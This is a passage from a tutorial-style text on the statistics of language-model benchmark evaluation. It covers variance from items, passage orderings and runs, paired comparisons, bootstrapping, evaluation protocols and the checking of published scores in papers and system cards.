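Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same problem when a language model did the marking. The study used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two responses is better. In simulations, 95% intervals based on one judging model and one prompt were reasonably reliable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000, only 78% of them contained the average over all the judges and prompts in the study.

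Giving each item its own random passage order avoids the bias, because variation in the gold passage's position then becomes part of V_order, whose contribution shrinks as n grows. Rotation also avoids the bias.

The 400 items still share a template. In Messing's test on MMLU, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and Messing excluded it because many of the responses were incomplete. Marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance in the score from 2.7% to 70%. An evaluator who uses one template should therefore say that the interval applies to that template, and check the template's output format before worrying about smaller differences in wording.

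### More items or more orderings

The formula can also show how best to spend a limited number of runs. These are the standard errors for five designs with the invented variances:

| Items | Orderings per item | Runs per ordering | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 2.00 points |
| 400 | 1 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.92 points |
| 400 | 5 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.79 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 1.79 points |
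| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.89 points |

Adding 100 items improves the estimate as much as running all 400 items in four more orderings, but takes a quarter as many runs in total. Even an unlimited number of orderings would leave a standard error of 1.73 points, because the test would still have only 400 items. If the evaluator repeats items, using a new ordering each time is better than reusing the same one, because it averages out V_order as well as V_run.

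Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by at most 23% for any model. Repetition would help more at a higher temperature or on a test with more questions of medium difficulty.

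Items often cost more than runs, however, because somebody has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of repeats, which also works for orderings:

K* = √[(V_order + V_run)/V_item × (cost of an item)/(cost of a run)]

With the invented variances, five orderings are best if a new item costs 75 times as much as a run. If an item costs only three times as much, one ordering is enough to estimate the score, though it can't show which answers are unstable.

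Messing's MMLU experiment supports adding questions before making repeated calls on the same ones. It tested a plan that used every available question before spreading further calls across different prompts. With the same number of model calls, asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as this plan's. At the larger call budgets, the plan's error was about half that of a plan that used one prompt throughout.

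Items don't all need the same number of runs. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) describes a method that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. In a test with 200 items and ten planned runs per item, it removed 57–97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, and calculate narrower intervals when the repeats mostly agree. An evaluator who wants to stop early should choose the stopping rule in advance, because checking after every batch and stopping as soon as model A has a significant lead would produce too many false positives.

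### Repeated answers are not new questions

Five marks for one item mostly repeat the same information, because an item that is easy in one run tends to be easy in the others. If a model always gave the same answer to an item, the last four runs would add no information. With the invented variances, treating the 2,000 marks as independent results would give a standard error of √(0.16/2,000), or 0.9 points, which is half the correct figure.

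The size of the mistake depends on how similar the marks for an item are. Let ρ be V_item divided by the sum of all three variances. Treating K marks per item as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of

√(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

In the example, ρ = 0.12/0.16 = 0.75, so the factor is √(1 + 4 × 0.75) = 2. Zhou and colleagues measured almost the same values on their programming problems, with a median ρ of 0.744 and intervals 2.05 times too narrow.

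The remedy is to average each item's marks first and calculate the standard error from the 400 averages:

standard error = (standard deviation of the item averages)/√400

This includes all three sources of variation and doesn't require estimating them separately. It also works for rotated orderings, because each item contributes only one number.

### Comparing A and B on the same items

If A and B answered different sets of items, part of the gap in their scores could come from one set being easier. With one ordering per item and a variance of 0.16 for each model, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.32/400), or 2.8 points. Giving both models the same items removes most of this problem, because a hard item usually lowers both scores.

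For a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts B's mark from A's on each item in each ordering, then can split the variance of these differences as before. Suppose the item component is 0.03 and the combined order-and-run component is 0.08.

| Orderings per item | Variance of the gap | Standard error | A 3-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.03 + 0.08)/400 | 1.66 points | 1.8 |
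| 5 | (0.03 + 0.016)/400 | 1.07 points | 2.8 |

These numbers fit the earlier example, in which each model had an order-and-run variance of 0.04. The two variances add up to 0.08 if the models' variations are uncorrelated. The item variance of the difference is as low as 0.03 only if the models largely agree on which items are hard, with a correlation of about 0.88 between their item averages. If the same orderings tend to help or harm both models, the 0.08 will be lower too, which is another reason to use the same orderings for both.

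Extra orderings help more when comparing two models than when estimating a single score. Pairing removes most of the variation between items, so with one ordering, order and runs account for 73% of the remaining variance, compared with 25% for a single score. New items would still be better than extra orderings if they were free. When an item costs about nine times as much as running both models once, five orderings are best.

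Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually contributes more to a paired difference than variation between questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, without pairing or repeated runs, two models with accuracies near 50% typically needed a gap of 11 points to be clearly different. Pairing reduced this gap to eight points, and pairing with many runs reduced it to between two and four. These results are compatible with the small gains that Zhou and colleagues found from repetition, because they measured those gains on single scores at a low temperature.

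Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce V_run. Suppose a model's probability of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. Then V_item is 1/12 and V_run is 1/6. With greedy decoding, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, so V_run falls to zero but V_item rises to 1/4. A single run is exactly as noisy as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces the noise. Wang saw a similar change on a programming benchmark, where most of the variation was between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

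Pairing doesn't remove every shared bias. If the gold passage always comes first and this raises A's accuracy by four points but B's by one, A's measured lead over B is three points too large, however many items are tested. Scoring can cause the same problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, points out that the error from a judge's preference for a particular system shrinks only with more judges, not more items.

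### Testing the gap

If each model has answered every item once, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose model A alone is right on 28 items and model B alone is right on 16, so A leads by 12 items, or three points. If neither model were better, each of these 44 items would be equally likely to favour A or B. The lead would then have a standard error of √44 ≈ 6.6 items, so a lead of 12 is 1.8 standard errors, as in the one-ordering row above. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time.

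With five orderings, the evaluator instead calculates one average difference per item. If A is right in four orderings and B in three, that item's difference is 0.2. The gap is the average of the 400 differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √400.

Resampling, also called bootstrapping, gives an interval without a formula for the variance. A program randomly draws 400 items from the original 400 with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. For each item drawn, it includes all ten marks, five for each model. It calculates the gap for the new sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. If some items come from the same article, the program should draw whole articles instead of single items.

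*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) uses both methods to compare models on medical exam questions in Spanish and English. Each of its 2,000 resamples draws questions by number and keeps both language versions and all the models' answers together, so a translation never counts as a new question. It also adjusts its McNemar tests because it makes ten comparisons with the same model. Without an adjustment, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

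Drawing individual marks instead of items would make the gap between A and B look more certain than it is. For the evaluator's original two-point gap, this mistake would give a standard error of 0.74 points, making the gap 2.7 standard errors wide. The correct figures are 1.07 points and 1.9 standard errors. The 95% interval runs from 0.1 points in B's favour to 4.1 in A's, so A is probably but not certainly better.

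Miller's formula for planning a test shows how many items would settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of each item's average difference)/δ²

With five orderings, that variance is 0.046, so detecting a three-point gap requires about 400 items and detecting a two-point gap requires about 900. The 400-question test is therefore about the right size for a three-point gap but too small to detect a two-point gap reliably. With one ordering, the same gaps would require about 960 and 2,160 items.

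### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The calculations so far treat the 400 items as a sample from a larger population. If the evaluator cares only about these items, V_item drops out of the formula because the items would be the same in every repetition. The standard error of one model's score with five orderings is then √(0.008/400), or about 0.4 points instead of 1.8.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions similar to those in the benchmark. A company choosing between models A and B to answer its customers' future questions needs to know their generalized accuracy.

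Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard can therefore correctly show which model did better on its questions without showing which would do better on new ones.

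Some published intervals apply only to the fixed set of questions, without making this clear. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out on a computer. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing included variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

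Keller and colleagues also use generalized linear mixed models, a kind of statistical model that estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. A simple version is

log(p_im/(1 − p_im)) = ability of model m − difficulty of question i

where p_im is the probability that model m answers question i correctly. A model with an ability of 1.4 has an 80% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 60% chance on one of difficulty 1. The analysis treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, which allows it to estimate accuracy on questions outside the benchmark.

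On GPQA-Diamond, mixed models produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging did, with similar accuracy estimates. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple mixed model above, for example, assumes that a question that is harder for one language model is harder for all. That assumption is wrong if A struggles with dates and B with names. Evaluators can check some assumptions against the data, but with only two language models to compare, averaging the differences by item is simpler and probably good enough.

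Mixed models can also reveal differences that don't appear in a benchmark's average. The tested language models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, results varied more between questions but less when a model answered the same question repeatedly. Repeating each question the same number of times would therefore help more on the logic task. The estimates of question difficulty were also only weakly related to the labels that GPQA-Diamond's question writers had assigned.

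### Small tests and repeated seeds

Very small tests leave much uncertainty even after many runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models with 20 random seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds across their benchmarks. The top of that range is hard to explain for AIME'24, which has 30 problems, because the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The larger figures may instead be the gap between high and low scores.

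Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. They then retested further-trained versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, using ten seeds for the AIME tests and three for MATH500. AIME'25 is the following year's competition. Each cell gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across seeds.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, the original | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 | 84.9% ± 0.3 |
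| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 | 85.1% ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% ± 5.5 | 24.0% ± 6.4 | 86.6% ± 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 | 87.8% ± 1.0 |

The researchers conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly, and that many gains from other training methods fall within the original model's variation between seeds. That standard is too strict for comparing averages, because the standard deviation describes single runs, and an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors if only the seeds vary, so it is probably better than the original model on those 30 problems. It gained only 1.7 points on AIME'25, so it may not be much better on new problems.

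The variation across the ten seeds doesn't measure how much the choice of problems affects the score. For the original model on AIME'24, a single run has a total standard error of √(0.287 × 0.713/30), or 8.3 points. Seeds account for 4.8 points of this, and because variances add rather than standard errors, the choice of problems accounts for about 6.7. Averaging ten seeds reduces the error from seeds to 1.5 points but leaves the error from the choice of problems unchanged, so the total is 6.9, and even thousands of runs would only reduce it to about 6.7.

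The usual formula for an interval, which assumes a normal distribution, can also fail on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that its intervals are usually too narrow with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets all 30 problems right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100%. The Wilson interval, an alternative for single percentages, runs from 89% to 100%.

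A 400-question comparison can have the same problem if the models rarely disagree. Suppose A alone is right on seven items and B alone on one. A's lead is 2.1 standard errors under the normal approximation, which is significant at the 5% level, but the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.07. With so few disagreements, the evaluator should use the exact test and read those eight items, since a single marking error could change the conclusion.

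## Writing the protocol and checking a published score

The evaluator has now settled the main choices for the 400-question test. Before anyone sees a score, the evaluator writes a protocol that lists these choices in the order they will be applied. Without one, the evaluator could easily raise the output limit or loosen the extraction rule after a disappointing result and report only the second attempt.

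### Ten steps in working order

1. State the target. Here it is the difference in average accuracy between A and B over all orderings of the passages, on questions like these 400, at recommended settings. Add the smallest gap that would change the decision.
2. Freeze the items and the template. Save the questions, reference answers and 2,000 passages in one file, and the template, extraction rule and marking rule in another. Record a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character. Keep another 50 questions for development.
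3. Save the orderings. Shuffle each item's passages once, write out the five rotations, and give every prompt its own name, such as "17-2" for item 17 in its second order.
4. Set decoding. List temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, reasoning effort and output limit for each model, including any left at the default.
5. Identify the serving stack. For an open model, that means the program and its version, the GPUs, the precision and any caching. For an online service, it may mean only the provider, the model identifier and the dates.
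6. Pilot the test on the development questions. Look at the exact text that reaches the model, read at least 20 responses, count how many hit the output limit, and check that the temperature setting takes effect. Make any changes now, because later ones would mean starting again.
7. Start the same-order control. Run 40 items five times each with nothing changed. If a model that should be sampling gives long answers that match word for word, a cache or a fixed seed is probably replaying them.
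8. Run the full test. Put the remaining control runs and all the other prompts, for both models, into one queue and shuffle it. A busy hour or an unannounced update will then affect A and B about equally. Retry requests that fail for network reasons, but never a response that is merely wrong or unreadable.
9. Analyse the results with a script written before step 8. It should average the marks for each item first, then calculate the gap, its interval, the flip rates and the number of failures.
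10. Publish the logs, including those of abandoned runs. Future models may train on public logs, so an evaluator who wants to reuse the questions can publish the marks, settings and hashes and share the text on request.

The main test and the control together take 3,600 runs per model, plus the pilot.

For each factor that can change the score, the evaluator needs to choose whether to fix it at one value, balance it so that every value appears equally often, sample it at random, or only record it.

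| Factor | Treatment | In the 400-question test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, passages, reference answers | Fix | The same file for both models |
| Template, extraction and marking | Fix | No changes after the pilot |
| Place of the gold passage | Balance | Each place once per item |
| Neighbouring passages | Sample | One random shuffle per item before rotation |
| Random draws of tokens | Sample | A different seed for every run, or none |
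| Temperature, effort, output limit | Fix for each model | Recommended values, with a check that they apply |
| Serving program, precision, GPUs | Fix for open models, record for online services | One set-up throughout, where the evaluator controls it |
| Server load | Sample | A shuffled queue spread over two days |
| Changes by the provider | Record | Dated model identifier and access dates |

Some of these treatments depend on what the evaluator wants to measure. If a product always lists search results from best to worst, the evaluator should keep the passages in that order, and if its users write their own instructions, the evaluator should sample templates.

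### What Inspect saves automatically

Software can fill in much of the record. Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), logs every evaluation. According to AISI's *Log Files*, each log contains the task, the model, the generation settings, token usage, and each item's input, output, reference answer and score. A separate command exports the run's configuration from the log.

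By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. That is enough to check whether a request included a temperature, but not whether the service applied it. With the option `--log-model-api`, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for every call. For several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, it also saves the ID of each request so that the provider can look it up. It doesn't save these IDs in batch mode, which submits many requests at once.

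In Inspect, an "epoch" is a repeat of the whole set of items, and the log viewer can show one item's results from every epoch together, so epochs suit the same-order control. The five rotated prompts should be separate items, with the passage order, GPUs and precision saved as metadata.

The prompts also need explicit IDs such as "17-2". Inspect can resume an interrupted evaluation and reuse the finished items, which it matches by ID. If the evaluator relies on automatic numbering and shuffles the prompts with a separate script, Inspect may match an old answer to the wrong prompt. Inspect detects shuffling only when the evaluator uses Inspect's own shuffle function.

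Inspect writes a log even when a run fails, so an evaluator should check that the status is "success" before analysing the log. If someone changes a mark with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and can record who made the change and why.

### A completed record

In this example, model A is an online service and model B is an open model on the evaluator's own server. All the names and results are invented. Both models received this prompt:

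```
Answer the question using the passages below.
Finish with a line that starts with "Answer:" and
gives only a name, a date or a short phrase.

Passage 1: {passage}
Passage 2: {passage}
Passage 3: {passage}
Passage 4: {passage}
Passage 5: {passage}

Question: {question}
```

| Entry | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | model-a-2026-09-15 | model-b-32b, weights revision 9f3c2e1 |
| Access dates | November 17–18, 2026 | November 17–18, 2026 |
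| Provider | The developer's online service | The evaluator's server |
| Software and hardware | Unknown | vLLM, container image 4be1c09, two H100 GPUs |
| Precision | Unknown | bfloat16 |
| Order list | orders.json, hash 51d0a7e | The same file |
| Orders for item 17 | 43152, 31524, 15243, 52431, 24315 | The same orders |
| Temperature | None sent; a pilot request with 0 returned an error | 0.6 requested; the pilot showed that the setting works |
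| Top-p | None sent | 0.95 |
| Reasoning effort | "Medium" | On, with no levels |
| Output limit | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Average output | 640 tokens | 1,510 tokens |
| Runs | 2,000 in the main test, 1,600 more in the control | The same |
| Answer extraction | Text after the last "Answer:", then exact match with a list of accepted forms | The same |
| Failures, counted as wrong | 5 reached the limit, 3 had no answer line | 15 reached the limit, 9 had no answer line |
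| Network errors, retried | 11 | 0 |
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 81.0% (77.5–84.5%) | 79.0% (75.5–82.5%) |
| Flip rate, five orders | 21.0% | 20.5% |
| Flip rate, same order five times | 9.0% | 8.5% |

Model A leads model B by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.1. Because the comparison is paired, readers shouldn't judge it by whether the two accuracy intervals overlap. Changing the passage order raised each model's flip rate by 12 points.

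If every failed response had been correct, A would have scored 81.4% and B 80.2%, narrowing the gap to 1.2 points. A buyer leaning towards A might therefore want to see B's 15 cut-off responses before deciding. The "unknown" entry is also useful, because readers can see from it that a later test of model A could differ for reasons that nobody outside the company can check.

### A smaller version

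An evaluator who can't do 3,600 runs per model can get most of the benefit from 800. The evaluator runs each of the 400 items once, in one of its five rotations, so that the gold passage is in each position for exactly 80 items. Both models get the same prompts. The evaluator then picks 50 items at random and runs each one in its other four orders and four more times in the order already used, which adds 400 runs.

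With the variances from the earlier example, this version has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 4.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the full test. With 50 items, a flip rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is precise enough to identify a very unstable model but not to rank two similar ones.

If 800 runs are still too many, the evaluator can skip the 50-item part and report no flip rate. Cutting the items to 200 instead would save no more runs and would raise the standard error of the gap from 1.66 points to about 2.3. Any version should keep the pilot, because it takes few runs and can catch a wrong output limit, which can ruin all the other runs.

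### Checking two papers against the record

Readers can check a published score by filling in the same record from the paper. Empty rows show what might have differed between two models, and the entries a paper provides are sometimes inconsistent with each other.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on tasks such as counting the letters in a word and recognising palindromes. It discloses more about its setup than most papers, including the temperature (0), top-p, repetition penalty, output limits, GPUs, serving program and, for most models, the precision. It also states that temperature zero "ensures reproducible outputs across runs for a given backend version".

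Larni and colleagues sent requests concurrently, which can change answers even if the software stays the same. They report no repeated runs, so their results don't show how much the answers vary between runs. They plan to list the software versions in a file that accompanies the code, which they had not released when the paper came out in October 2026.

The Gemma4-31B runs with thinking on may have accidentally repeated the runs with thinking off. The researchers report that thinking made essentially no difference on the four easiest tasks. With four solved examples in the prompt, accuracy in the two modes was identical to one decimal place on four of the six tasks, for both English words and random strings. But the paper also reports an average of zero thinking tokens in the "on" runs.

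Thinking may never have switched on, in which case the two runs were nearly repeats at temperature zero. The outputs would then not have been fully reproducible, because at least 14 of the 400 marks differed on a task that asks how many edits turn one string into another. Alternatively, the software may have failed to count the tokens. It also recorded zero tokens for GPT-OSS-20B on several tasks, although that model ran only in thinking mode and did far better than the others on the string-editing task. Either way, the comparison can't establish that thinking doesn't help Gemma.

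Inference errors, whatever their cause, also account for nearly all of the accuracy DeepSeek-R1-32B lost on palindromes when it was given four examples. Its score fell from 95.0% with no examples to 85.0% with four, which could be misread as the examples confusing the model. In the four-example test, 118 of the 800 responses (14.8%) were inference errors, which counted as wrong, and the model got all but two of the other questions right.

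Some findings don't depend on exact repeatability. With four examples, Qwen3.6-27B was 6.6 points more accurate at palindromes with thinking off. The reported odds ratio of 27.5 implies that the model answered 55 questions correctly only with thinking off and two only with thinking on. Random changes between runs would almost never produce such a lopsided split. But without examples, thinking raised accuracy by 3.6 points, so the result doesn't apply to zero-shot prompts.

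The second paper, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, July 2026), is a benchmark that gave seven models 615 questions from business school cases. Another model graded the answers against checklists. The paper lists a temperature of 0 for all seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, and reasoning at about medium effort where the service supported it.

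At least two of those entries are doubtful, because Dai and Fan found that OpenAI's service rejects a temperature setting for the GPT-5 family. Fable 5 may have no temperature control either. Patel and colleagues don't state whether each service accepted the setting. A rejected request would have produced no answer to grade, so a gateway may have removed the setting. The record should list the temperature for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 as "0 requested, unclear whether applied".

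This matters most for the comparison between companies. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 81.6%, behind GPT-5.4 at 87.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 88.4%. If the listed settings applied where the services allowed them, Gemini ran at temperature zero, against Google's advice for Gemini 3 models, while GPT-5.4 ran at its default. The paper has no evidence that this lowered Gemini's score, but a rerun at the default temperature would settle the question. A difference in decoding is unlikely to explain the 23-point improvement from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, because the improvement is much too large.

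The intervals are also slightly too narrow because Patel and colleagues resampled single questions. The 615 questions come from 238 cases, and questions from the same case tend to be similarly difficult, with a correlation of 0.22. Resampling whole cases would widen the intervals by roughly 16%. GPT-5.4's margin of error would grow from about 1.5 points to 1.7, which changes none of the main conclusions.

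### Comparing scores in system cards

Many quoted scores come from system cards or model cards, where developers describe a new model and its test results. Their methods can differ considerably. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic reported coding results in the Claude Fable 5 card at maximum effort with default sampling, averaged over five trials unless otherwise noted. Competitors' scores came from their own cards.

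Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* also reports scores from default sampling, with one attempt per question unless Google specified otherwise. Google averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks. For other companies' models, it mostly used the results those companies published, and chose results obtained with the most reasoning where it could.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because most usage is at that level, and capability tests at maximum effort, to find an upper bound. Both choices make sense, but a reader can't assume that a model would get both the published safety score and the published capability score at any one setting.

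A model's effort setting can greatly change its lead over another model. On FrontierCode Diamond, a difficult programming benchmark, Digital Applied reports that Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% throughout. Fable 5's lead therefore grew from about six points to about 25. On Patel and colleagues' business questions, Fable 5 scored 88.0%, almost the same as Sonnet 4.6, and they suggest that training for software engineering may not improve this sort of work. But they ran Fable 5 at medium effort and limited its reasoning and answer to 10,000 tokens in total, which could also have lowered its score.

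Maximum effort isn't always the best setting, however. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected the model's best effort level on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high", according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic also changed the model name on figures in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable". Anyone who quotes a card should therefore give the version's date. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists these dates, such as October 13, 2026, for Gemini 4 Argon.

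The exact model version matters too. Google's 2025 model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, lists the service Google used and two model identifiers, one from March and one from May. That is unusually precise, but a reader would still need to know which of the two models produced a particular score.

Two scores from one developer are usually comparable if the model versions are clear and the benchmark, effort, tools and number of attempts are the same. Comparing scores from two developers also requires similar prompts and marking rules. If a benchmark supplies passages, two developers could use the same questions but arrange the passages differently, so the reader should check the order in the benchmark's code or saved prompts.

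A 2025 forum post, *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, shows how much these details can matter. Google had published scores of 82.8% and 86.4% for two Gemini models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. Tests by the poster and by the testing company Artificial Analysis came out three to four points lower, a difference of six to eight of the benchmark's 198 questions. The poster asked whether Google had used a different prompt, tools or several attempts. Until a developer answers such questions, a three-point lead over another company's published score on the same benchmark is too small to show which model is better.
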